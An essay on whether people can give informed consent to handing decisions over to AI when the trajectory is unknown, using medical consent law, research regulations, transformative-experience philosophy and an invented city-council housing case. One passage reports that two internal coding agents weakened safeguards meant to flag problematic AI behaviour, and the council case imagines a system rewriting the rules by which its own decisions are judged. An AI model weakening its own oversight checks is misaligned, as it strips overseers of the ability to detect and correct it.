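# Informed consent to handing decisions over to AI when no one knows where it will lead

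## What is someone agreeing to when they hand decisions to AI without knowing where it leads?

Informed consent is permission that someone gives after learning what they are permitting. It is most closely associated with medicine, where a surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating. That agreement counts only if the patient has the relevant information, chooses freely and has the capacity to decide. Sexual ethics, business ethics and political philosophy have their own versions. In most of these settings, the person asking for consent can at least describe what they are asking for.

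People now give AI systems permission to answer their mail, carry out part of their firm's research or sort applications for a public service. The first permission is often small, but larger ones may follow, and neither the people who give them nor the companies that build the systems can say where the sequence will stop. Can anyone validly consent to the whole sequence when they can see only the first step and nobody has yet designed the later ones?

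### What consent does

Philosophers use "consent" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. According to Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, the relevant kind of consent releases people from duties. A dentist has a duty not to drill a stranger's teeth, but if the stranger sits down and says yes, that duty lapses for the appointment. *Consent and Normativity* similarly says that B may not do something until A consents but may do it afterwards, and treats this as common ground among nearly all philosophers. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* instead defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. For present purposes the two definitions are equivalent, because the patient has a right against the drilling exactly when the dentist has a duty not to drill. From here on, valid consent means consent that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person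 who gives it. If the dentist lied about what the drilling was for, it still wrongs the patient, even if the patient signed every form.

The permission is also limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". For example, a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not permitted the same touch for some other purpose. *The Scope of Consent* likewise holds that consent brings about limited changes, against a background of rights that the person already has. This matters a great deal with AI, because permission to answer letters is not obviously permission for whatever answering them leads to.

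Wanting something is different from consenting to it. A patient can consent to an operation they dread. A patient can also hope for an operation without saying so, and a surgeon who guessed this and went ahead would wrong them. If most people say in a poll that they would like faster service, they have expressed a preference, but they haven't changed anyone's duties.

Acquiescence is harder to distinguish from consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that "consent" in English can mean a state of mind in which a person goes along with something, but medical consent seems to need some outward expression as well. A patient who sees a nurse coming with a syringe and does not protest has consented, because convention treats that silence as permission. No convention treats failing to carry a card that forbids organ removal as permission, so a person without such a card has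 not consented to it. Software makes cases like the missing card common. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company switches its personal assistants on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. An employee who finds the assistant running and leaves it alone has gone along with it, but has not necessarily consented to it.

Consent partly displaced trust in medicine, which for much of its history rested on confidence in the doctor's judgement. The doctrine of informed consent became dominant only in the twentieth century. Consenting differs from simply trusting the doctor because the patient keeps the judgement and permits one thing, rather than giving up the judgement and hoping it goes well. A patient can do either without the other. People seem to trust AI applications too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska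 and colleagues, 2026), an account of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, lists among the risks that users disclose sensitive personal information in exchange for convenience, often because they trust the software as they would a person. Whether or not that trust is well placed, it does not specify what the software may do.

### Handoffs at three scales

Here, a handoff means giving an AI system decisions that people used to make, whether or not a person can still overrule it. The definition covers both cases because the power to overrule varies so much in practice. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a human supervisor may see only the final output, when the event that mattered happened several steps earlier, in a subtask the system delegated or a search it ran. The supervisor can still say no, but someone or something else has been making the decisions.

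The smallest handoffs involve one person. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal assistants, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then they had required a $100 plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI advertises that Dots take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. Users still have to approve some actions. In one of the company's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. The user therefore still decides whether to request the refund,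 but hands over the earlier decision about which things in their inbox deserve attention.

An organisation can do the same with its own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, gives figures on how far its researchers delegate to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. However, running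 time is a poor measure of the output's quality, and researchers complained in interviews about the agents' judgement.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. For the question of consent, this possible change in assignments may matter more than the success rates, because delegation spreads as hundreds of people adjust what they pass on, task by task, and nobody has to approve the total. That delegation can still become hard to reverse. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the exact number deserves little weight, but the answer suggests that respondents do not regard the agents as optional.

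At the largest scale, a whole society comes to rely on AI in its economy and its government. The economic change is already visible in the use of Codex, an OpenAI agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These are one company's figures about its own product, compiled by its employees and paid contractors, and they cover work rather than public administration. Government could follow the same path, office by office. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" worry about this scale, where people might lose their influence through many small transfers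 that nobody had reason to resist. Consent is also hardest to locate here, because a society has no moment of agreement comparable to a Dots user connecting an account or a company buying a licence.

All three cases involve more than a single handoff. A trajectory is the whole series of handoffs that follows from the first, including those nobody has yet planned. (Engineers also use the word for the much shorter sequence of actions an agent takes on one task.) Even the Dots user is on a trajectory. Someone who connected an email account when the product launched in September gave permission to a particular assistant, and by November OpenAI had begun routing some of that assistant's tasks to different, cheaper models under the same permission.

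### Why this is not an ordinary risk

People often consent to things whose outcome is uncertain. A gambler at a roulette wheel doesn't know where the ball will land but knows the number of pockets, the odds on each and the payout. A surgical patient is in roughly the same position if the surgeon can say that two in every hundred patients get an infection, and if that figure comes from enough similar patients. When the odds are known, the standard way to reason about a risk is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and compare the total with what the alternatives offer.

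*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the American research organisation RAND, deals with problems where that sum cannot be started. It gives the standard account of deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes how the main forces relate to each other, what probabilities to give the important variables, and how to value the outcomes. Without a model, there is no reliable list of outcomes to put numbers on. If only the probabilities are missing, the list exists but nobody can weight it. And if people value the outcomes differently, they can do the same arithmetic correctly and reach opposite answers.

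The words "cannot agree" make the definition much broader. Experts who are each confident in their own forecast still face deep uncertainty if their forecasts conflict and nothing available would settle the disagreement.

Lempert and colleagues also point out that the people who live in the long-term future will shape it by their own decisions. So part of what a person would like to know before first handing decisions to AI is what other people will choose to do afterward. Better testing of today's AI system would not reveal this, because those people have not chosen yet.

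RAND's summary *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* criticises "predict-then-act" methods, which require a forecast before anyone can act, because they encourage overconfidence. Ordinary informed consent works in much the same way, since the surgeon predicts the outcome and the patient then decides. Lempert and colleagues propose instead to test near-term strategies against hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios, look for strategies that do reasonably well across most of them, and revise the chosen strategy as new information comes in. This is sensible advice for whoever is choosing a policy, but following it does not give them anyone's permission, just as a surgeon whose plan allows for every complication still needs the patient's consent.

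### The city council

An invented case makes the difficulty easier to see. A city council has a long waiting list for public housing and too few staff, and it brings in an AI system. Over some years the system's work grows:

1. It answer letters about housing.
2. It ranks the applications.
3. It decides them.
4. It sets the housing budget.
5. It revises the rules by which it does all this.

The council asks residents to agree at stage 1, which the leaflet describes accurately. Software will reply to letters about housing, and replies will come sooner. A resident who says yes on that basis seems to have given valid consent to having software answer their letters.

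The stakes rise at later stages. A mistake at stage 1 may leave an applicant needing a second letter. At stage 3 they can lose a home, and at stage 4 the system determines how many homes there are to give out. At stage 5 the system writes the standard for judging whether its own decisions are mistaken. This can happen without a council asking for it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

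Suppose a careful resident brings the leaflet to the council and asks where this is going. The councillors have no plan to disclose, and they honestly expect to stop at letters. Stage 2 will look attractive only later, when the system already holds every applicant's details and the backlog is still there, and the councillors who approve stage 4 may not have stood for election yet. If the council had been hiding a plan for all five stages, it could correct that familiar fault by publishing the plan and asking residents again.

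Every part of the definition of deep uncertainty therefore applies to the resident's question. The council has no tested model of how staff, applicants and landlords will behave once a machine ranks the list. It has no set of similar cities in which to count how often stage 1 ends in stage 5. Residents also disagree about what a good result would be, since some would happily give up a hearing before a human official to get a decision in a week, and others would feel they had lost what mattered.

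*From Hippocrates to AI* (2025), an essay published on the AI platform Hugging Face, uses the phrase "consent gap" for a related problem with personal data, where one click on "I agree" can permit uses that nobody foresaw at the time. The council's case goes further because residents may be giving up a say in later decisions, including decisions about the system itself. To know what they are permitting, they would need to know which handoffs will follow the first, how each will work and whether anyone will be able to undo it. Neither the council nor the company that sold it the system can tell them this at stage 1, when the council asks for consent, because the information that consent seems to need does not exist yet.

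## What makes consent valid in medicine, and how much of it can an AI handoff meet?

Doctors and medical researchers also ask people to agree to things nobody can fully predict, and they have had rules for doing so since the 1940s. Those rules are a good first test for the council's leaflet.

### From Nuremberg to "autonomous authorization"

The Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece advised physicians not to tell patients about their condition, because many had got worse on hearing it. In the 1980s, British judges still worried about doctors telling patients too much, as the UK Supreme Court recalled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

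The break came in research after the Second World War, when American judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi camps. The resulting Nuremberg Code made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also required the subject to know and comprehend enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision", so a signature alone was never meant to be enough.

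In the 1970s autonomy, a person's control over their own choices, replaced protection as bioethicists' predominant reason for requiring consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Consent protects patients because they care more about their own welfare than their doctors do, but protection can't explain why a doctor must not force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who will die without it. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the classic statement of the autonomy view, treats informed consent as "autonomous authorization": the patient understands the proposal, is free from other people's control, and authorises the treatment rather than merely going along with it. On this view, a council that proves its software serves residents well has still not shown that they authorised it.

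Bioethicists commonly list five conditions for valid consent, according to Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020):

- **Capacity:** the person is able to make the decision.
- **Disclosure:** the party asking tells them what they need to know.
- **Understanding:** they grasp it.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody forces or threatens them into it.
- **The act of consent:** they actually say yes, or do something that counts as saying yes.

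The other four conditions matter only if the person has capacity. Bromwich and Millum argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that a competent person holds two distinct rights: a power to change what others owe them and a claim against paternalism. Someone without capacity lacks both, and another person may make certain decisions for them.

### How much the doctor has to tell

Most of the law on informed consent concerns disclosure. Under a professional standard, doctors must tell patients whatever competent doctors usually tell them. Under a reasonable-patient standard, they must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. An individual standard goes further and requires them to disclose what the particular patient would want to know, given values that other people might find odd.

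The American turning point was *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when a neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on his back in 1959. About one in a hundred such operations led to paralysis. Spence did not mention this risk, and when Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. A day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that it was bad practice to tell patients about the risk, because they might refuse surgery they needed.

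The court ordered a new trial and replaced the professional standard with a materiality standard, under which a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. It reasoned that letting medical custom determine what doctors must disclose would give doctors control over a decision that belongs to the patient. It also doubted that such a custom existed, and suspected that doctors who testified to one were often giving their own opinions. The court did not adopt the individual standard because a doctor cannot read a patient's mind, and it judged doctors on what they knew or should have known at the time.

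British law came later and went a little further. Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk, because women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the baby was seriously injured. The Scottish courts had looked mainly at the small chance of grave harm to the child, but the Supreme Court held that the doctor should have disclosed the chance of the emergency itself, which could be traumatic and dangerous for the mother too.

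The Supreme Court combined the two patient-centred standards, so a risk is material if a reasonable person would care about it or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. It cited an Australian case in which a doctor had not told a woman already blind in one eye about a risk to the other. The judges added that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. They also harshly criticised leaving it to patients to ask about risks, since those who know least are the least able to think of the right question.

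Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, reports that US states are still split almost evenly between professional and patient-centred standards for what doctors must disclose. He thinks the two may be converging, because the medical profession now expects doctors to tell patients what matters to them, though he admits that this is partly a hope.

### What research rules do about the unknown

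A researcher is in a more awkward position than a surgeon, because the point of a trial is to find out something nobody knows yet. The US rules for research on human subjects deal with this directly. Section 46.116 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) first requires researchers to describe the study's purpose, procedures, expected duration and "reasonably foreseeable risks". When appropriate, they must add that the procedure "may involve risks to the subject … that are currently unforeseeable". (A parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations still had that wording about unforeseeable risks in July 2026.)

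Two other provisions make that warning more useful. Researchers must, again when appropriate, promise to tell participants about "significant new findings" that emerge during the study and might affect whether they want to stay in it. They must also normally tell participants that they may "discontinue participation at any time without penalty or loss of benefits" they are otherwise entitled to.

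A bare warning about unforeseeable risks shows the participant only that the list of risks is incomplete, which is true of almost everything people do. The warning becomes useful if the participant will also be told about any unexpected danger that appears and can then leave. The rules also forbid researchers to use the consent form to escape liability for negligence, so a participant who accepts an unknown risk has not agreed to carelessness.

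### How much the person has to understand

Patients often don't understand a risk even when a doctor discloses it perfectly. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of trial participants. They estimated that 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, 74.7% understood that taking part was voluntary, and 74.7% understood the nature of the study.

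A newer systematic review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), found lower comprehension. More than 50% of participants understood voluntary participation, freedom to withdraw and blinding (keeping them from knowing which treatment they get), and these were the topics they understood best. They had particular trouble with risks, side effects and how chance decides who gets a placebo. Only a small minority clearly understood everything they had agreed to. The reviewers could not assess the risk of bias in the underlying studies, so the exact levels are uncertain. Still, both reviews suggest that many people enter trials without understanding basic facts about them.

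Better paperwork does not reliably fix this. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, most patients did not understand randomisation, and some thought doctors had assigned them to a group on clinical grounds, even though patients and members of the public had helped design the materials. But in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, which studied participants in research on diabetes in pregnancy, everyone understood randomisation.

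Whether this is a scandal depends on what valid consent requires. The standard view, as Bromwich (2014) calls it, is that participants must adequately understand what researchers disclose. Bromwich points out that if this view is right, many trials that otherwise seem unproblematic are unethical.

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich avoid that conclusion by asking much less of participants. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* they argue that a person need only understand that they are giving consent, how to exercise their right to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. For the third, both parties must share an understanding of how the consent will change what one may do to the other. Disclosure has a separate purpose. In earlier work, Bromwich and Millum (2013) treat withholding relevant information as a kind of fraud, so a researcher who clearly explains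 a risk has not cheated a participant who fails to take it in.

Faden and Beauchamp require more, because a patient who does not understand the risks and alternatives has not autonomously authorised anything. Their view also explains why a surgeon who needs an operation hardly needs a colleague to recite its risks. The surgeon already understands them, and on this view the source of that understanding doesn't matter.

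Dougherty takes a position between these two. He agrees that the party asking for consent only has to take reasonable steps to inform the other. He imagines a researcher in 1900 who gives a patient a radium enema and tells them everything then known about it, and another in 2000 who gives the same treatment but keeps quiet about the radiation. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher broke a duty to inform them, because nobody in 1900 had discovered the danger.

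Yet Dougherty thinks reasonable steps are sometimes not enough. In another of his cases, a refugee is trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language, so the medic mimes pulling the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

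The medic has explained as much as anyone could, but Dougherty denies that the thumbs-up is valid consent, because the refugee does not know about the paralysis or the other options. The medic must instead do whatever is in the refugee's best interests. Dougherty concludes from cases like this that valid consent requires a person to know the main risks and benefits and that alternatives exist, even when the other party cannot communicate this. The person need not know lesser facts, such as the exact nature of minor side effects.

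Dougherty's argument is more convincing than the minimal view, at least when the stakes are high. A defender of the minimal view could correctly reply that the refugee understood what the medic was going to do, but that seems a poor basis for saying that the refugee accepted an even chance of paralysis.

### What the council's residents could meet

When the handoff covers only the letters, and not the later stages, most adults on the housing list have the capacity to decide who answers their post. As in hospitals, somebody else can decide for those who do not. Residents can easily give consent by ticking a box and returning the form. The leaflet tells them what the software will do. To satisfy the British judges, it should probably also give the software's error rate and say whether a person could reply instead, both of which the council can find out. A resident who reads all that understands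 enough to consent on any of the views above.

Voluntariness needs more care, because applicants may fear that refusing the software will push them down the list, much as patients fear that their care will suffer if they turn down their own doctor's study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the norm in medicine is to treat consent as invalid when such a fear is well founded, and people often think it involuntary even when the fear is groundless, because the doctor has so much power. The council has similar power over someone who needs a home. It could largely solve the problem by letting applicants choose to have staff answer their letters, and by hiding that choice from the people who rank applications.

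So residents could validly consent to the letters. If the council treats the same ticked box as consent to everything that follows, capacity raises no new problem, but disclosure does. Any reasonable resident would care that the system might one day decide who gets a home, so the later stages are clearly material. But the duty to disclose covers only what the doctor knows or should know, and councillors who honestly expect to stop at letters know of no later stages. Arguably they should at least know that such systems tend to be given more work. They could then adapt the American wording to warn that the software may lead to uses that are currently unforeseeable. The council would have done about as much as a researcher does at the start of a trial, but residents would have learned very little.

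A professional standard would help residents even less. The D.C. Circuit doubted that surgeons had a real custom about disclosing risks, and councils have had far less time to develop one for AI.

Residents cannot meet the requirement of understanding when they consent to the trajectory. They cannot meet even Millum and Bromwich's short list, which requires both sides to share an understanding of what the consent permits. The council itself lacks that understanding, because it cannot say whether the resident is permitting a machine to rank applications, set a budget or do something nobody has thought of.

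Dougherty allows a patient to accept the risk of not knowing some facts. A patient who cannot follow an account of the side effects can still take responsibility for them after learning that there is, say, a large chance of minor ones. The patient then knows roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. The council cannot give the resident even that rough a description of the trajectory, so the resident cannot accept the risk on the same basis.

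Replying "Do whatever you think best" would not help the resident either. Dougherty discusses someone who agrees to let a friend surprise them. If the surprise is a punch, they can fairly complain that they never agreed to that, because they had a range of likelier surprises in mind. Dougherty defends this reading only tentatively, and he finds it harder to apply when the person could not have imagined the surprise. The same difficulty arises for a resident who has never heard of a system that rewrites its own rules.

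The council might compare itself to the researcher of 1900, who could not disclose an undiscovered danger. That excuse is fairly good for councillors who never thought of the later stages. It is much weaker once the careful resident has asked where this is going and they find they cannot answer. They then know that residents are agreeing without the main facts, just as the medic knew that the refugee was. But the medic had to rescue someone within minutes, whereas the council can keep its staff answering letters while it thinks. Patients sometimes consent to treatments whose effects no one can know beforehand, so ignorance may not always rule out consent, but the council cannot just assume that its own case is an exception.

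### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Even if a council met all five conditions, the consent it sought would differ from a patient's, because an operation has an end. US research rules require participants to be told how long their involvement is expected to last, but the letter-answering software has no expected duration. Medical treatment can also be open-ended, since one procedure may reveal the need for another. According to Hall, the American Law Institute, which summarises case law for courts, therefore applies its draft rules on disclosure to a whole "course of treatment". But a patient who agrees to a biopsy has not agreed to the surgery that may follow, and the surgeon will normally ask again. A council that adds ranking to a system it already runs might treat the change as a software update and not ask for consent again.

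Doctors can also usually draw on a record of past cases. Spence could put the risk of paralysis at about one per cent because surgeons had performed the operation many times. The council could similarly test its letter-answering software by checking a few hundred replies before sending any, but it can't first try the whole course of handing decisions over to AI in another city.

Consent does not make up for missing tests, as Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue about hospital AI in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. If a doctor has reason to think a diagnostic tool is faulty, they write, the patient's agreement does not make it acceptable to use. A hospital must first show that its tools are safe, effective and fair, and only then ask which ones patients should be free to choose. Trial participants agree to unproven treatments, but a review board has examined the plan beforehand and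 the trial exists to produce the missing evidence, whereas nobody has to run the council's later stages as a trial.

It also matters whose interests the party asking for consent serves. The D.C. Circuit called the patient's dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject" and concluded that doctors owe patients more than parties to an ordinary bargain owe each other. A council has public duties to its residents. The company that sold it the software probably understands the product better but owes residents less, because its contract is with the council. Someone who subscribes to a personal AI assistant deals directly with the seller, but in most commercial transactions sellers have no legal duty to disclose everything relevant. Like AI companies, medical researchers have aims of their own, and they generally face stricter consent procedures than doctors offering equally intrusive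 care. By analogy, AI companies should have to tell people more than a doctor would.

The last difference matters most for the council. One patient can refuse an operation that every expert in the hospital recommends, and the refusal doesn't harm other patients. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients already lack this choice with some medical AI. A patient can decline to talk to a mental-health chatbot, but typically neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out of an alert in the hospital's records system that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

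The council's letters are like the chatbot, but its later stages are increasingly like the alert. An applicant who objects to the ranking still has to be ranked, and the housing budget applies to everyone. A resident whose objection can't stop the system lacks the power to refuse that makes a patient's consent worth asking for, but if one objection could stop it, a single resident would decide for the whole city.

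The US Code of Federal Regulations already lets a review board waive consent for research on public benefit programmes, including how people obtain the benefits, if state or local officials run or approve the research and it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The general waiver in the same section covers only research with minimal risk, but this one has no such limit. An American city would therefore not need applicants' consent to study software that decides housing applications, if its review board approved the waiver.

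## Can consent be informed when the outcome cannot be known in advance?

People agree to some of the biggest changes in their lives, such as marriage, parenthood or surrogacy, without knowing what those changes will be like. If they can give informed consent to these changes, the council has a precedent for its housing system. Some philosophers doubt that such consent can be informed, however much anyone tells people beforehand.

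### What nobody can find out beforehand

Susan Dodds and Karen Jones argued in 1989 that a woman cannot give fully informed consent to a surrogacy contract, because she promises to give up a child she has not yet carried. She may be sure that she won't become attached to it, but nobody can predict in detail how a pregnancy will affect her. If she does become attached, her feelings ought to count in the decision, but she has already made it. Dodds and Jones concluded that such contracts are wrong even when the woman signs freely. Terese McFadden wrote in 1988 that near the end of her own surrogate pregnancy, she realised she wanted to keep the baby.

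A more careful doctor could not have helped her. Her ignorance was irreducible, meaning that she could overcome it only by living through the experience, not by further inquiry.

The philosopher L. A. Paul developed a general theory of such cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, which can be as trivial as the taste of a new fruit. Other experiences change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her main example is having a first child. Another is an offer to become a vampire. A vegan who loves sunbathing cannot imagine what being a vampire is like, and after the change would find both sunbathing and the vegan diet disgusting.

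People choosing under risk are supposed to weigh what each possible outcome is worth to them by how likely it is. A gambler can do this because they already know what the money is worth to them. Paul argues that people usually judge what an experience would be worth by imagining it, and that someone without children cannot reliably imagine having their own, so they cannot do the calculation. Even if they could, they would still have to choose between the values they hold now and those they would hold as a parent.

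Prospective parents know roughly what will happen, but not what it will be worth to them. The city council doesn't know what will happen either.

### Jacobs on psychedelic therapy

In psychedelic therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with a psychotherapist's support, usually for depression or addiction. Jacobs (2023) argues in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that patients cannot give informed consent to it. Under the drug, some patients lose the sense of a boundary between themselves and the world, which they often find impossible to describe afterward. Some also come out with different priorities. In one study, smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit seven times took psilocybin to help them stop. Those who quit often later rated quitting as one of the least important effects.

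Jacobs separates two functions of informed consent. The first is to prevent trespass, meaning treatment without permission. The second is to help patients choose what fits their values, so that someone who badly wants children does not unknowingly accept a drug that makes them sterile.

Jacobs thinks patients can meet the first requirement. People can authorise things they know very little about. For example, someone who pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, for an unknown surprise, may be foolish but has still made their own choice. Medical consent requires more understanding than that, but Jacobs thinks patients generally know enough to give permission if they have heard a frank account of the possible changes and perhaps talked to former patients.

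He thinks nobody can fulfil the second function, because patients would have to weigh an experience they cannot imagine, using values that the experience may replace. Former patients can't convey the experience to them, just as a Carthusian monk can't convey what it is like to keep silent for life.

Jacobs argues that doctors can still offer treatment if informed consent is impossible, because nobody can require the impossible and medicine already has other ways to justify treatment, such as decisions by a proxy. He wants doctors to keep requiring valid permission, to tell patients that they are taking a leap of faith, and perhaps to stop calling the result "informed consent".

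One objection is that people marry without knowing what marriage will do to them, and everyone accepts their consent. Jacobs replies that marriage is unlike the relationship between doctor and patient, in which the doctor knows much more and owes the patient a duty of care. In this respect, the council looks more like a doctor than a spouse.

### Villiger's reply

*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) defends consent to psychedelic therapy. Villiger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, has also answered the general form of the argument from ignorance, beginning by asking which part of informed consent is supposed to fail. It cannot be disclosure, because a doctor can tell a prospective surrogate everything that anyone knows, including that she cannot foresee her own feelings. If anything is missing, it is understanding, so the dispute is about how much a patient has to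 understand.

Villiger thinks Jacobs asks for too much. Patients need to understand the relevant facts, and a woman who cannot imagine becoming attached to the child can still understand that she might. The requirement of understanding exists to narrow the gap between what the doctor and the patient know. Once the doctor has explained the risks and benefits and been open about what nobody can know, the patient understands as much as the requirement was meant to ensure. Villiger points out that even Julian Savulescu, whose account of autonomous choice in medicine is among the most demanding, lets patients explore the unknown if they have first gathered the facts they can.

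Some patients will still want to know exactly how they will feel afterwards. Villiger answers that doctors have no duty to provide this information, because it does not exist and "ought" implies "can".

He also asks what would follow if Jacobs were right. Doctors would presumably have to refuse treatments that might transform the patient, and the list is long. It could include fertility treatment, cochlear implants for deaf people, and surgery that gives sight to someone born blind. A rule that bioethicists adopted to protect patients' choices would end up taking those choices away for the patients' own good, which is the paternalism it was supposed to replace. (Jacobs avoids this by allowing treatment on some other basis, but he does so by giving up the claim that the consent is informed.)

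The point about paternalism is the best of these. Villiger's appeal to "ought implies can" clears the doctor but doesn't show that the patient consented. Dougherty's medic also did everything possible to explain, yet Dougherty thinks the refugee's consent was not valid. So Villiger has to rely on his claim that patients can grasp the possibility of an outcome they can't imagine. That is plausible for surrogacy, where the woman knows that she will be pregnant for about nine months and then give up a child. The only thing she doesn't know is how she will feel about it.

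### What regret can show

Villiger looks for evidence that people do understand transformative choices. One case is body integrity identity disorder, in which people feel that a healthy limb does not belong to their body. Many of them rehearse life without it, for instance by tying up a leg and using crutches. Kasten and Noll (2014) followed up 21 people who had obtained an amputation. They were very happy with their bodies and felt complete, and none regretted the surgery. Most people with the disorder say they want surgery to make their body match their true self, so Villiger takes the result as a sign that they can know what they are choosing.

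The group was small, though, and it left out anyone whose amputation had not succeeded. The participants also gave their verdict after the change, which is a problem for nearly all evidence of this sort. For example, most surrogate mothers do not regret surrogacy, and Busby and Vun inferred in 2010 that these women must have understood what they were agreeing to. Villiger rejects the inference, although it would help his case, because a treatment may change people so much that they now value a result they would have refused had they foreseen it. Jacobs similarly argues that a regret rate of 0% among Paul's vampires would not reassure anyone wondering whether to become one.

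A high regret rate is also hard to interpret. About 20% of women who are sterilised at 30 or younger later regret it. Some of those who regret it may have understood that they might change their minds, and accepted that risk. The figure doesn't show that the women with regrets misunderstood the choice, or that the rest understood it.

Mathony and Messerli (2022) did not measure regret but compared how well people forecast their own feelings about transformative and ordinary experiences. People were about equally bad at both, which suggests that transformation adds no special difficulty. Villiger is cautious about this result. Paul does not think that the value of an experience is only how it feels, and a forecast of someone's feelings leaves out whether they want to become the person the experience would make them. Better information can also correct a bad forecast about an ordinary operation,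 but not one that rests on irreducible ignorance. If people understand everyday treatments as poorly as transformative ones, the study may even cast doubt on consent to ordinary treatments.

The same caution applies to the council. Suppose it reaches stage 3, where the system decides who gets a home, and a survey finds nearly all residents content. That would be good news about the service but poor evidence that they had consented to this arrangement at stage 1, because some may have stopped wanting the human hearing they lost.

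### Choosing to leave a bad situation

In his defence of psychedelic therapy, Villiger accepts Jacobs's demanding standard for the sake of argument and tries to meet it. He argues that people with severe depression know from painful experience what depression is like, even though they can't know what the drug will be like.

He borrows the argument's structure from the philosopher Rachel McKinnon's work on gender transition. McKinnon reduces the choice to four outcomes: a person transitions or does not, and is happy or unhappy. Many trans people have learned from experience that being happy without transitioning is practically impossible for them. They are choosing between almost certain unhappiness and a transition that may make them happy, with unknown odds. Since transition can hardly make things worse and may make them much better, it is rational for them to choose it even if they cannot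 imagine what it will be like.

Therapy could make a patient worse, so Villiger adds that the patient needs a rough idea of how likely it is to help or harm them, and by how much. He finds the research available in 2024 encouraging. In one meta-analysis, 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. At each of two research centres, 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions, and a review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm that it could attribute directly to the drugs. Patients who cannot imagine the outcome can rely on this evidence instead.

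The figure of 0.9% probably understates the risk that matters most here, because it measures symptoms rather than the changes in values and relationships that started the dispute. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies that Jacobs cites, 18% of participants reported that their values had changed for the better, but 5% reported a change for the worse, and 7% thought their relationships had suffered.

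Villiger limits his conclusion in two ways. First, it covers only patients like those in the trials, treated under similarly close supervision, and he wants researchers to study the effects as clinics gradually relax that supervision. Second, it depends on how bad the patient's present situation is. He doubts that most smokers qualify, since the ones who later thought quitting unimportant had apparently not been suffering much from smoking, and had not understood what the treatment would mean for them. For smokers, he suggests trying more predictable treatments first. The argument does not cover Paul's example of a blind saxophonist, who has built his career and his sense of himself around sound, because an operation to give him sight would not rescue him from a life he wants to leave.

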